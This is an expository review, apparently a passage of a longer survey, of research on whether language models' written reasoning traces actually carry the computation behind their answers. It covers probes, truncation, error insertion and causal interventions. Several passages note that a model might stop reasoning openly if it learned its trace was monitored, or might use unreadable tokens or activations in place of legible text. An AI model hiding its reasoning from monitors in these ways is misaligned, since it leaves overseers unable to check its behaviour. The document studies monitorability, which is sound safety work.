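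In a side claim that rests on a different assumption, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a trace of linear length can't handle every context-free language, a class that includes nested brackets, unless some method can parse them all in about n² steps. The best method they cite takes about n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. OpenAI has since proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, so that method needs more than n² steps, although a different one might not.

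### Needing to write and tending to write

The theorems apply to problems that a model can't solve without writing, but models also write at length about problems they could answer at once. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* to think out loud, where the model can't complete the task without a trace, from the *propensity* to do so, where it could but tends to write its reasoning anyway. A model that follows the coin one move at a time needs to write if there are a thousand moves, but it may still write a sentence when there is only one, because of its training.

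A model's propensity to reason in its trace is less dependable than its need to do so. For example, Korbak and colleagues say that a penalty on trace length might teach a model to skip important steps. A model might also stop reasoning openly if it learned that someone was monitoring its trace. Neither change could remove steps that the model needs to write out, unless it also lost the ability to do the task. Researchers have already caught models misbehaving by reading their traces, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this success came from necessity and how much from propensity. The usual tests of a trace's faithfulness don't separate the two either.

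The distinction also explains why supporters of this view expect early answers on easy questions. If a question takes fewer steps than one forward pass allows, as the quick judgments in the probe experiments probably do, the model can have the answer before it writes anything, and it writes the trace out of propensity. Both views predict early answers on such questions, so finding one with a probe doesn't favor either view.

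The views disagree about problems with many dependent steps. A simple probe reading activations from before the trace is a shallow computation on the question. If a model solves long random sequences almost perfectly with its trace, the theorem of He and colleagues implies that such a probe can't predict the model's answers much better than chance, because a probe that could would also solve the problem. On the detached-narrator reading, the probe should be able to predict them. This difference makes the serial-computation view testable, provided its supporters have a separate measure of difficulty, such as the number of dependent steps. Otherwise they could call a question easy whenever someone found an early answer.

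Even on a hard problem, an answer can become readable before the trace states it. For example, once the three-layer model has written that the coin is in box 5 after five moves, it can work out the remaining three moves in a single pass, and a probe might then find "box 3" in its activations. The last written steps would be unnecessary, but the model could not have reached that point without the earlier ones. Whether the answer is already fixed at that point is a separate question.

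### How far the limits reach in practice

The theorems imply that a fixed model fails on sufficiently long inputs, but they don't give the length at which it fails. To measure this length for small transformers, He and colleagues trained them to give the running result at every position in the sequence, without a written trace. A two-layer model stayed correct for about 8 moves, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. This is far more than one move per layer, so the models must somehow combine moves in parallel.

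Each doubling of the number of layers multiplied the reach by a little under four. If that continued, a 64-layer model trained for this task could follow several thousand moves in one pass. This estimate is based on only three data points, but it suggests that the architecture alone would allow a large model to answer many everyday questions without writing out its reasoning, since few of them involve thousands of steps that each depend on the last.

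In practice, large models fall well short of this. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt listed what each rotation does. Without a useful trace, no model got more than 3 percent right, even with only four rotations, while the largest model got 62 percent right on four rotations with its full trace. The models did just as badly without a trace on a version in which the order of the moves doesn't matter, even though a single pass could in principle solve that version by counting.

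The theorems therefore don't explain these failures. The models apparently haven't learned to do in one pass what their architecture would allow, so they need the trace because of their training. They would still fail without it, but this need is less permanent than an architectural limit, because further training could teach a model to solve some of these problems in its activations. For ordinary mathematics benchmarks, He and colleagues treat the ceiling as unknown, and only experiments can show how much a particular model depends on its trace.

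The theorems also allow a trace to contain a few results that the model needs among a great deal of unnecessary repetition and commentary. Eight moves require at most eight written numbers, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens.

The necessary tokens also don't have to make sense to a reader. In Feng and colleagues' construction, the trace looks like ordinary mathematics, with one simplification per line. In Li and colleagues' construction, it is a string of gate outputs, and someone who didn't know the circuit would see only zeros and ones. Both serve equally well as working memory. The serial argument depends on the tokens carrying results from one pass to the next, which a row of dots fixed in advance can't do. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use tokens with meanings people can't decode. They expect traces to stay readable by default because models learn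 from human text before they learn to reason at length, but they warn that more reinforcement learning could make traces less readable.

A model may not need tokens, since some experimental designs feed a list of activations back into it instead of a written word. He et al. show that the same limit applies to a fixed number of these steps, so the model would still need more of them for longer problems. The activations would serve as its working memory, but there would be no text to read.

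## Whether an answer that can be read early is already settled

On both views, a probe can sometimes read a model's answer long before the trace ends. The detached-narrator view also requires the answer to be settled by then. Being able to read the answer early is weak evidence that it is settled, because an answer can be readable for several other reasons.

### How an unsettled answer can be readable

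A probe can predict an answer from the wording of the question alone, even if the model has not yet decided, because the wording makes some answers likelier than others. *Why2Speak* checks for this with a text-only baseline, which predicted the model's decision with an AUC of 0.63. Probes on the activations scored 0.64 to 0.68 through three-quarters of the trace, close enough to the baseline that the difference could be chance, and then reached 0.976 at the end. The decision seems to have formed late, although without the baseline a researcher might have reported a weak early one.

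Cox and colleagues think their probes find general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a stored answer. They call such a concept a pre-committed answer if it is enough to determine what the model says, but it may be only one influence on the decision. On the anachronism questions, where their probes were almost perfect, they replaced the model's trace with a misleading one, and 52 to 78 percent of the answers changed, depending on the model. They describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them. However, another model wrote the misleading traces, so the tested models' own reasoning might never have changed these answers.

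A probe can also succeed by predicting where the reasoning will lead. In the extreme case, a model always picks its most likely next token, so the question determines the entire trace. A good enough predictor could then work out the answer from the question even if the model needed every step to reach it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out a similar problem with restarting such a model partway through its trace. The model will write the same ending every time, so this test can't show when it settled on an answer.

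An early answer signal may also come from the next word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues ran their two-probe control for this and got opposite results in two settings. On synthetic puzzles, they probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. The next-candidate probe was right 97 percent of the time and the final-answer probe 22 percent, with chance at 19. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects, the final answer was the easier one to read in Qwen3-8B. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the trace had mentioned any option, so an early answer signal can be more than the next word. The two settings differ in model, task, probe and position, and Han and colleagues can't tell which difference matters.

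Multiple-choice questions also make prediction easier. With four options, a probe gets a quarter right by chance and half if it can rule out two wrong ones. Models tend to discuss the options in order, too. In one of Han and colleagues' runs, a next-option probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 43 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

Boppana and colleagues, whose main results come from four-option questions, found evidence that some early answers last. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, their probe started at 90 percent confidence or more and never dropped below that level. But an answer can still change after the probe reaches high confidence partway through. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer based on Python 2's rules. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the versions, and both the trace and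 the probe switched to another answer.

### When an early guess matches the final answer

Forced answering avoids some of these problems, because the guess comes from the model itself. The usual next step is to count how often the early guess matches the final answer. In this invented example, a researcher does so for 100 questions:

| | Questions | Early guesses that are right | Final answers that are right |
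|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the guess | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Final answer differs from the guess | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| All questions | 100 | 65 | 82 |

Accuracy rises from 65 percent for the guess to 82 percent for the final answer. The whole gain comes from the 20 questions where the answer changed, since a wrong answer can't become right without changing. The guess predicts the final answer the other 80 percent of the time, and the reasoning may look unnecessary on those questions, but nobody knows in advance which 20 answers will change.

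*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a trace 0 if the early answer matches the final one and 1 if it differs. The model in the example would average 0.20, despite the 17-point gain. The paper acknowledges that this test measures whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it influenced the answer.

The 80 matches also don't mean that 80 answers were settled early. If the questions have four options, some matches are luck. A model that had its answer early on 73 questions and guessed at random on the other 27 would match on about seven of those, for a total of 80. In other cases, the early guess may be a leaning that the model went on to test in its reasoning and could have overturned.

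### Carries and answers in addition

Addition is a good test of whether a decodable answer is already settled, because researchers know exactly what every intermediate result should be. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage of its later training. The SFT copy had learned from example answers. The DPO copy had also learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, and the fully trained copy had also had reinforcement learning. The problems were sums of two numbers with two, four or six digits.

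Dalton first trained probes to read whether a carry enters a given column. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71 percent of the time for the SFT copy and 74 percent for the fully trained copy. Always choosing the more common case would have scored 57 percent. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, accuracy was 57 and 61 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore made carries only slightly more readable, and they weren't very readable before it. Probes for the digits of the result did worse than their baseline, so this part of the study concerns an intermediate quantity, not an early reading of the answer.

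The next question was whether changing the carry inside the model would change its answer. Take 1234 + 2315 = 3549, where no carry enters the tens column. If an intervention made the model continue as though one did, the answer should become 3559, with every other digit unchanged. Dalton tried three methods:

- Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions.
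- A method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of 64 test pairs for the SFT copy and 12.5 percent for the fully trained one. It swapped about half of the activation's dimensions.
- Copying the activations of eight tokens from one problem to another produced the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs.

The carry was readable, but none of the methods reliably controlled it. Dalton doesn't conclude that the model ignores the information, since it may be spread over more tokens and layers than the interventions reached, or stored in a form they couldn't isolate.

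Dalton then tested the answers directly. Each of the three copies wrote traces for 77 problems, and all three had to answer from every partial trace. A trace counted as committed from the first cut where the forced answer was right and stayed right at every later cut. Halfway through, 0 to 19 percent of traces were committed, depending on which copy wrote the trace and which one read it. At 80 percent of the way through, at most 44 percent were committed, and at the end, 40 to 84 percent were.

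A second experiment complicates this apparently strong evidence that answers settle late. On 100 easier sums, the SFT and fully trained copies were right 99 and 98 percent of the time when they answered at once. When Dalton cut their traces two-thirds of the way through, accuracy fell to about 20 percent, and with the complete trace it recovered to between 89 and 96 percent. Dalton suggests that a partial trace pulls the forced answer toward a partial result, such as the total of one column, while the activations may still hold the information needed for the full answer. The late commitment could therefore be partly an effect of the cuts. The definition also leaves out any trace that settled early on a wrong answer.

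Dalton also swapped traces between the copies. Traces from the fully trained copy led to higher accuracy than the others' traces whichever copy read them, and the three copies did about equally well when given the same trace. On the 100 easier sums, replacing the SFT copy's trace with the fully trained copy's raised the SFT copy's accuracy from 89 to 96 percent and the fully trained copy's from 91 to 95. The later training seems to have improved how the model writes traces more than how it uses them. On these sums, even the better traces led to no higher accuracy than answering at once.

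On a broader set that included six-digit sums, writing a trace raised the fully trained copy's accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 percent. It corrected 32 wrong answers and made 14 correct ones wrong. The other two copies had no statistically significant gain, although the difference between the SFT and fully trained copies' gains could be due to chance.

The most direct evidence that a trace can overturn an answer available early comes from ten of the easier sums. Both copies solved them correctly without a trace, but the SFT copy's own trace led to a wrong answer. After reading that trace, the SFT copy gave the wrong answer on all ten and the fully trained copy on seven. The sample is small, and the copies may have taken a wrong total from the end of the trace.

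Finally, Dalton stopped the model from attending to chosen sentences while it wrote the rest of the trace. Hiding the sentence that uses a carry did little more harm than hiding a random one, apparently because the sentence before it usually states the carry too. Hiding both cut the fully trained copy's accuracy from 93 to 54 percent, while hiding a random pair cut it to 79 percent. Hiding the carry pair also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, a sentence can look unnecessary just because the trace repeats its content.

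### What a forced stop measures

Inserting the end-of-reasoning marker doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two methods that save computation by stopping a trace once the model's trial answers look confident or consistent. Some models kept reasoning in the answer section after the inserted marker and later wrote a second one. QwQ-32B did this on an average of 34 percent of problems with one method and 23 percent with the other. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 16 and 28 percent, while two other models stayed below 3 percent.

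Koh and colleagues looked more closely at the distilled model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It never resumed reasoning after ending naturally, but it resumed about 40 percent of the time when the cut removed nearly all of the trace. On the harder AIME competition, the median continuation was 4,674 tokens with one of the methods. A researcher who takes the last answer in such an output would treat an answer that followed thousands of tokens of further reasoning as if it had been available at the cut, and the answer would seem to have settled earlier than it did.

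Some of that extra reasoning was useful. Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the inserted marker, which made most of the continuations stop. Accuracy fell from 92 to 80 percent on the 99 MATH problems where the distilled model had kept reasoning, and from 84 to 68 percent on 44 grade-school problems. It rose slightly on the problems where the model had stopped properly, so the change in attention wasn't harmful in general. The stopping method had selected these points because the model was confident in its trial answer, but in some cases that answer evidently still needed more reasoning.

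Boppana and colleagues read the probabilities of the four options immediately after the cut, so the model cannot resume reasoning before it answers. Their prompt is still text that the model would not have written at that point. They suggest this may be why forced answers trail the probe in smaller models. If so, the method would make answers seem to settle later than they do.

Averaging over many traces can also mislead. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the average probability of the forced answer rises steadily over the trace, but in most individual traces it jumps. The average doesn't show when the jump happens in any one trace. An average of 50 percent at the halfway point may mean that the probability is already near 100 percent in half the traces and still near zero in the other half.

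### How an intervention can change the mechanism

Interventions are meant to show whether a model uses a piece of information, but they may also change how the model works. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. When they changed a digit in one step of the trace, the next number changed to match 39 percent of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when the model only had to copy the finished total, it gave the original total instead of the edited one about half the time. On its face, this suggests that the model often gets the number from somewhere other than the text.

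Kang and colleagues then examined one addition step, where the model had followed the altered number 21 percent of the time. When they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on unaltered sums, it followed the altered number 73 percent of the time. With patterns from other altered sums, the rate was 15 percent, so imposing recorded patterns wasn't enough to produce the increase. The model apparently shifts its attention away from a number that doesn't fit, and may rely heavily on the same step when the number is correct.

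The effect was smaller at most other steps, and the frozen patterns are an unusual condition. Still, an answer may survive tampering because the model switched to a backup, so its survival is poor evidence that the model had already settled it. Kang and colleagues note that the opposite error is also possible, since changing a signal the model normally ignores can activate a dormant route to the output. So a flipped answer in the steering experiments may overstate what the early signal does in an ordinary run.

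### Tests that would show an answer is settled

In an appendix headed "Decodability Is Not Commitment", Dalton writes that decoding an answer early does not show whether the model would currently give that answer, whether that preference would survive the remaining computation, or whether the decoded feature causes the output. Dalton recommends comparing probe readings with the model's preference between answers, persistence across later cuts, and the results of causal interventions.

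Zhang and colleagues built the first two comparisons into a definition. At each token, they compute how much probability the model gives to "yes" and to "no". The model counts as committed to an answer once that answer has at least 88 percent of their combined probability, provided that it stays ahead until the model states it. They tested Qwen3-4B on short tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even. The answer typically appeared after 37 to 54 tokens, and the model had committed to it 17 to 31 tokens earlier on average. Because the definition uses the model's own final answer, it also detects early commitment to wrong answers. But they followed only one path per question. Repeated restarts would show whether the answer also stays ahead on other paths.

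To test whether the early signal causes the final answer, a researcher would change the decoded signal only at the early point, let the model continue undisturbed, and see whether the final answer changes to match. The steering experiments on pre-trace answers don't test this, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote. When Zhang and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B, its measured preference shifted but its written answer did not reliably change.

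Other interventions have had mixed results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the answer token from the activations changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23 percent of cases for one model on mathematics problems and up to 55 percent for a larger one on a logic benchmark. The direction affects the output in those cases, but removing it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. An exploratory test by Han and colleagues suggests that activations can control the next word without controlling the final answer. They swapped the activations just before one candidate's name for those before another's. The next name changed to match in 70 percent of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without a swap.

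A researcher needs both the persistence test and the causal test because they measure different things. If an answer persists when the trace is cut and restarted at later points, but changing the decoded signal has no effect on it, the answer may be settled and the probe may be reading a by-product. If changing the signal alters the final answer, but ordinary restarts often end in a different answer, the signal is an early leaning that the rest of the trace can still overturn.

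## What cutting or corrupting the reasoning does to the answer

If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete or falsify its reasoning, the reasoning looks decorative. The test needs no access to activations, so outsiders can run it even on commercial models. The share of answers that change ranges from almost none to a large majority, partly because models and tasks differ and partly because the tests measure different things.

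### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrase

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. It wasn't a reasoning model, and its traces averaged only four sentences. The researchers collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, which ranged from school science to algebra.

In the truncation test, researchers made the model answer before the trace and after each sentence, then checked whether each answer matched the one after the full trace. If the answers already match after one sentence out of four, the other three probably did little to change them.

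In the mistake test, the model continued from a sentence with an inserted error. One question stated that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four televisions. Without an error, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 percent. When the error changed 24 percent to 20 percent in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

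The paraphrase test checks whether a trace helps because its exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Another model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase of those sentences would still have included it. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks, so the benefit probably comes from what the sentences mean. A fourth test replaced the trace with dots, which didn't improve accuracy.

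### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues plot the match rate against the share of the trace the model has seen, then summarize the results as the area between that curve and a line at 100 percent. An area near 0 means the model gives its final answer almost from the start.

Suppose, as an invented example, that answers to four-sentence traces match the full-trace answer 40 percent of the time with no sentences kept, then 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent of the time with one, two, three and four kept. Averaging each pair of neighboring values gives 45, 60, 80 and 95 percent. The mean of those is the area under the curve, 0.70, so the area over the curve is 0.30, which is the score for four-sentence traces. The overall score averages the scores for each trace length, weighted by how common that length is. If 60 percent of traces had four sentences and the other 40 percent had three sentences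 and a score of 0.20, the overall score would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26.

The table shows the scores for truncation and for inserted mistakes, next to the model's accuracy.

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 1.0 |
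| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.8 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 percent of the time on the three school science tasks. Much of this difference follows from the model's accuracy. On ARC Easy, the model was right about 96 percent of the time with or without a trace. Its two answers to a question can differ only when at least one is wrong, so they could have differed on at most about 8 percent of questions. On AQuA, which has five options, the model without a trace did only a little better than guessing, so it often had no good early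 answer for the trace to confirm.

The truncation scores have little correlation with the accuracy gained from reasoning. LogiQA has the second-highest score, but reasoning added only one point to its accuracy. HellaSwag and MMLU have the same score, although reasoning lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other. The score measures how much the trace influences the answer, whether it helps or hurts. Traces could therefore influence many answers without changing accuracy much, if they turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong.

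Adding mistakes scores higher than truncating the reasoning on every task. A mistake can mislead the model, while truncation only withholds information. But the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and because it picks its words partly at random, some answers would probably have changed even without the mistake. Generating new continuations from the unaltered sentence would show how many.

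### Sensitivity to the answer line

Traces usually state the answer at the end, which also affects tests that corrupt different parts of them. *The Last Word Often Wins* gives models finished solutions to grade-school math problems and corrupts one third of each solution at a time. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 97 or 98 percent of the time when the errors were in the first or middle third, but only 21 percent of the time when they were in the last. This drop alone doesn't establish that the important computation happens near the end, because the last third usually includes the stated answer.

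But the last third also contained the line "The answer is" followed by a number. With that line removed, corrupting the last third lowered the model's score by 4 percentage points instead of 76. In another condition, the reasoning was correct and only the final line was wrong. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer from that line every time. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1 percent, so this kind of copying may be mainly a problem in tests of small models.

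The answer may therefore change only because the model copied a false conclusion from the corrupted reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* also recommends a control in which the model sees the question without any reasoning. If the model does just as well in that control, its resistance to corruption is weak evidence about how it uses reasoning.

### Removing one sentence at a time

In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested large models, including commercial ones, with sixteen models and six tasks in the latest version. They split each response into sentences, deleted one, and showed the model the question and the remaining sentences. A model's *necessity* rate is the share of sentences whose deletion changes its answer. Its *sufficiency* rate is the share of sentences that lead it back to its original answer when each is shown without the others.

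Claude Opus 4.6 had a necessity rate of 1.7 percent on 486 medical questions, and 89 percent of its sentences were sufficient alone. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern decorative and find it in most of the models. The exceptions include models trained to reason:

| Model | Necessity, film review sentiment | Necessity, grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 4% |
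| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 40% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% |

Researchers conclude from such comparisons that reinforcement learning for reasoning is the strongest predictor of whether a model uses its reasoning steps, and that model size matters little.

A simpler possible explanation for the low rates is that the model sees the question again. Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that asking for the answer in a new turn lets a model work it out again. In the sentiment test, the prompt includes the film review. A model that can judge a short review immediately will give the same answer whichever sentence of the reasoning is missing, so the test provides little evidence of how it reached its original answer. The sufficiency test has the same weakness because the model sees the review alongside the single sentence.

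The high rates may partly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Basu and Chakraborty had to correct the program for one task, sorting news by topic, which raised Claude's accuracy from 27 to 86 percent and cut its necessity rate from 73 to 3.5 percent. The results for o4-mini on sentiment also look suspicious. A single sentence led it back to its original answer only about 2 percent of the time, although random guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. If many of its responses contained no readable answer and the program counted them as changed, the 88 percent is too high, and the case that reinforcement learning makes the difference is weaker than it looks.

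### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues measure changes in probability, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. For each step s, they calculate a True-Thinking Score:

TTS(s) = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

N = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

S = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

Here y is the answer the model gives after its full trace, C is the text before the step, and C′ and s′ are corrupted versions of that text and the step. Corrupting a step means adding a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to each number in it, or deleting the step if it has no numbers. The probability of y is then measured after appending "The final result is".

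The necessity effect, N, is the difference the step makes when everything before it is intact. The sufficiency effect, S, is the difference it makes when the earlier numbers are wrong. The check in the pen example had an N of 0.02 and an S of 0.60, so its score was 0.31. Zhao and colleagues ignore the sign because a step that pushes the model away from its answer also influences it.

They count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that corrupting it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, over 30 percent of steps in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 percent in Qwen3.6-35B meet this definition. High scores are rare, at least in the small models. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4 percent of steps on AIME problems score above 0.3.

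But a low score can also mean that the researchers stopped the trace before the model could use the step, as with step 1 of the pen example. Most of the low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations, as we would expect if this happens often. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and may miss some causal routes.

Stopping right after the step also affects which steps look important. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher. Jia and Mu found the opposite when they corrupted one step of a trace by Gemma-2-9B, cut the trace there and let the model continue. The model answered wrongly 34 percent of the time when the error came a quarter of the way through, and 23 percent when it came three-quarters of the way through. These results are compatible because a late step is close to the answer and so has a large effect on an immediate reply, while an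 early error has more steps to spread through.

To check their score, Zhao and colleagues removed many steps at once and asked the model to answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly as high-scoring steps were removed. The low-scoring half is therefore mostly dispensable as a group, which deleting a single step could not show. However, a step that states the answer is likely to score high, so it would usually remain when low-scoring steps were removed and disappear when high-scoring ones were. The model may have been copying the answer from that step.

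A second experiment avoids this problem by having the model write new traces. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned traces. Its average trace on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. That is a reduction of one third, although the abstract calls it 66 percent. The result shows that the model can reach the same accuracy with less text, but not that it ignored the extra text it wrote before this training. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss other work on pruning.

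### The redundancy objection

Traces repeat information, so deleting one step can leave the answer unchanged even when that step contributed to it. In the pen example, step 2 works out the price of 10.80 euros and step 3 checks it. Suppose the trace stops there and the model gives 10.80 a probability of 97 percent. With step 3 deleted, the probability is still 90 percent, because step 2 gives the price. With only step 2 deleted, it might be 96 percent, because the check also contains the price. Deleting both leaves only the information that six packs are needed, and the probability drops to 35 percent. Testing one step at a time would suggest that neither matters much.

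In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Qwen 2.5-3B rarely answered correctly without a solution to read, though each third of the solution looks nearly dispensable. Given solutions with the answer line removed, the model was right 96 percent of the time. With any one third corrupted, it was right 90 to 94 percent of the time. When it saw only the question and had to answer at once, it was right 6 percent of the time.

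Basu and Chakraborty describe a similar pattern in Kimi-K2.5, which they call scaffolding. The model's math accuracy rose by 94 points when it wrote a trace, even though deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1 percent of the time. The gain implies that the model got almost every grade-school problem wrong without a trace. That is surprising, and the grader may have failed to read some of the model's short answers.

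Larger-scale results also suggest that redundancy is common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of steps on MATH-500 can be removed one at a time without changing the answer a judge reaches from the rest. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for the smallest part of a trace that is still enough for the answer. With an ordinary prompt, its measure of redundancy is 0.46, which suggests that a little over half of the trace has to stay. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it is in the direction the objection predicts, since many steps that can be removed one at a time can't all be removed together.

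Redundancy can explain GPT-5.4's necessity rate of 0.1 percent on sentiment, though Basu and Chakraborty try to rule it out with a calculation. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one route in k, so the necessity rate should be at most 1/k. They infer that a rate of 0.1 percent would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a short film review. But the inequality makes 1,000 the maximum, not the minimum. If either of two routes is enough to reach the answer, deleting any single step leaves at least one intact, and the necessity rate is zero.

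Their sufficiency test doesn't establish whether the reasoning is decorative either. They take high sufficiency as a sign of decoration, because a model that needs only one sentence isn't combining information from several. But steps 2 and 3 of the pen example are each sufficient, and neither is necessary, because both contain the result. Zhao and colleagues do the opposite and give a higher score to a step that can produce the answer while the earlier numbers are wrong. This reading is better when the worry is redundancy, and it is why the check scores 0.31 instead of 0.01.

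Still, the True-Thinking Score detects only some kinds of redundancy. Suppose a model solves a problem twice, using two methods with four steps each. Corrupting one middle step of the second method changes nothing, because the first method has already given the answer. Keeping that step intact while corrupting everything before it doesn't help either, because the step depends on those around it. Both effects are near zero, although the model might fail if it lost both solutions. Corrupting whole groups of steps would reveal this, but the number of groups doubles with every added step.

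Another weakness of sufficiency is that a step that states the answer is sufficient whether or not it contains any reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) calls such steps shortcuts and identifies them separately, because they can spoil a test of whether a longer set of steps is sufficient.

### When a model ignores or repairs an error

An answer can also survive corruption because the model dealt with the error. Jia and Mu sort their 21,238 continuations into three outcomes, using only questions that Gemma-2-9B had first answered correctly. In 28 percent, the model followed the error to a wrong answer. In 27 percent, it pointed out the error and recovered. In the remaining 45 percent, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, an outcome they call silent bypass.

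The share of wrong answers is fairly reliable, but the split between correction and bypass is not. Another language model sorted the continuations, and when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions, the share of recovered continuations labeled as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 percent. Two human annotators, who agreed with each other almost every time, labeled many of the supposed corrections as bypass.

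A model that points out an error in its reasoning must have processed the error and compared it with something, such as the question, an earlier step or its own calculation. An explicit correction is therefore evidence that the model checks its reasoning, even though the final answer stays the same.

Silent bypass is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning did not determine the answer in these cases. But suppose a researcher changes "six packs" to "eight packs" in the pen example, and the model then writes, "Six packs cost 12 euros." The model has ignored the false sentence, but its final answer may well depend on the correct one it just wrote. Kang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-OSS 20B shifted its attention away from altered numbers.

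It helps to check the text a model writes after an inserted error as well as its final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and compares both with the correct solution. If the later text goes wrong and the answer is still right, the answer probably came from somewhere other than the visible calculation. That would be much better evidence that the reasoning is decorative than a correct answer alone.

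An answer may survive an inserted error because the model never registered the error. To rule this out, Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* counts a trace as decorative only if the answer survives and the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. About a fifth of trials across eleven leading models met both conditions. A model that silently corrects the error could still meet them, though, because it can repeat a false step without relying on it.

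Steering offers some evidence that models can use steps they normally ignore. When a model answered correctly despite a corrupted step, Zhao and colleagues steered that step's activations in a direction associated with high True-Thinking Scores. On competition problems, this made 55 percent of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's answers wrong, compared with 4 percent for a random direction. In a distilled Llama model, the figures were 18 and 3.5 percent. The wrong answers weren't necessarily the ones the errors implied, so steering may have caused some unrelated mistakes. Jia and Mu tried to use a single steering direction to switch a model from silently bypassing an error to following it, and failed in all 726 attempts.

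### What an unchanged answer shows

An unchanged answer is most informative when the whole trace is missing. If a model gives the same answer without the trace, as usually happened on ARC Easy, it didn't need to write anything to reach that answer. It may still have used the trace when it had one, just as someone who can add two numbers mentally may use paper when it's available.

If a test removes or corrupts only one step and the answer stays the same, the model could reach that answer without the correct version of the step. But it may have made up for the loss by using the question, the other steps or, in some tests, anything more it wrote before answering. The step is decorative only if the model did not compensate in any of these ways. A test comes much closer to showing this if it removes related steps together and compares the result with the model's answer to the question alone.

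Most of these experiments also give the model a finished trace, so it reads the solution instead of writing it. The model may need a calculation to get a result, but not once a later sentence states that result. Deleting the calculation from the finished trace tests only whether the model still needs it.

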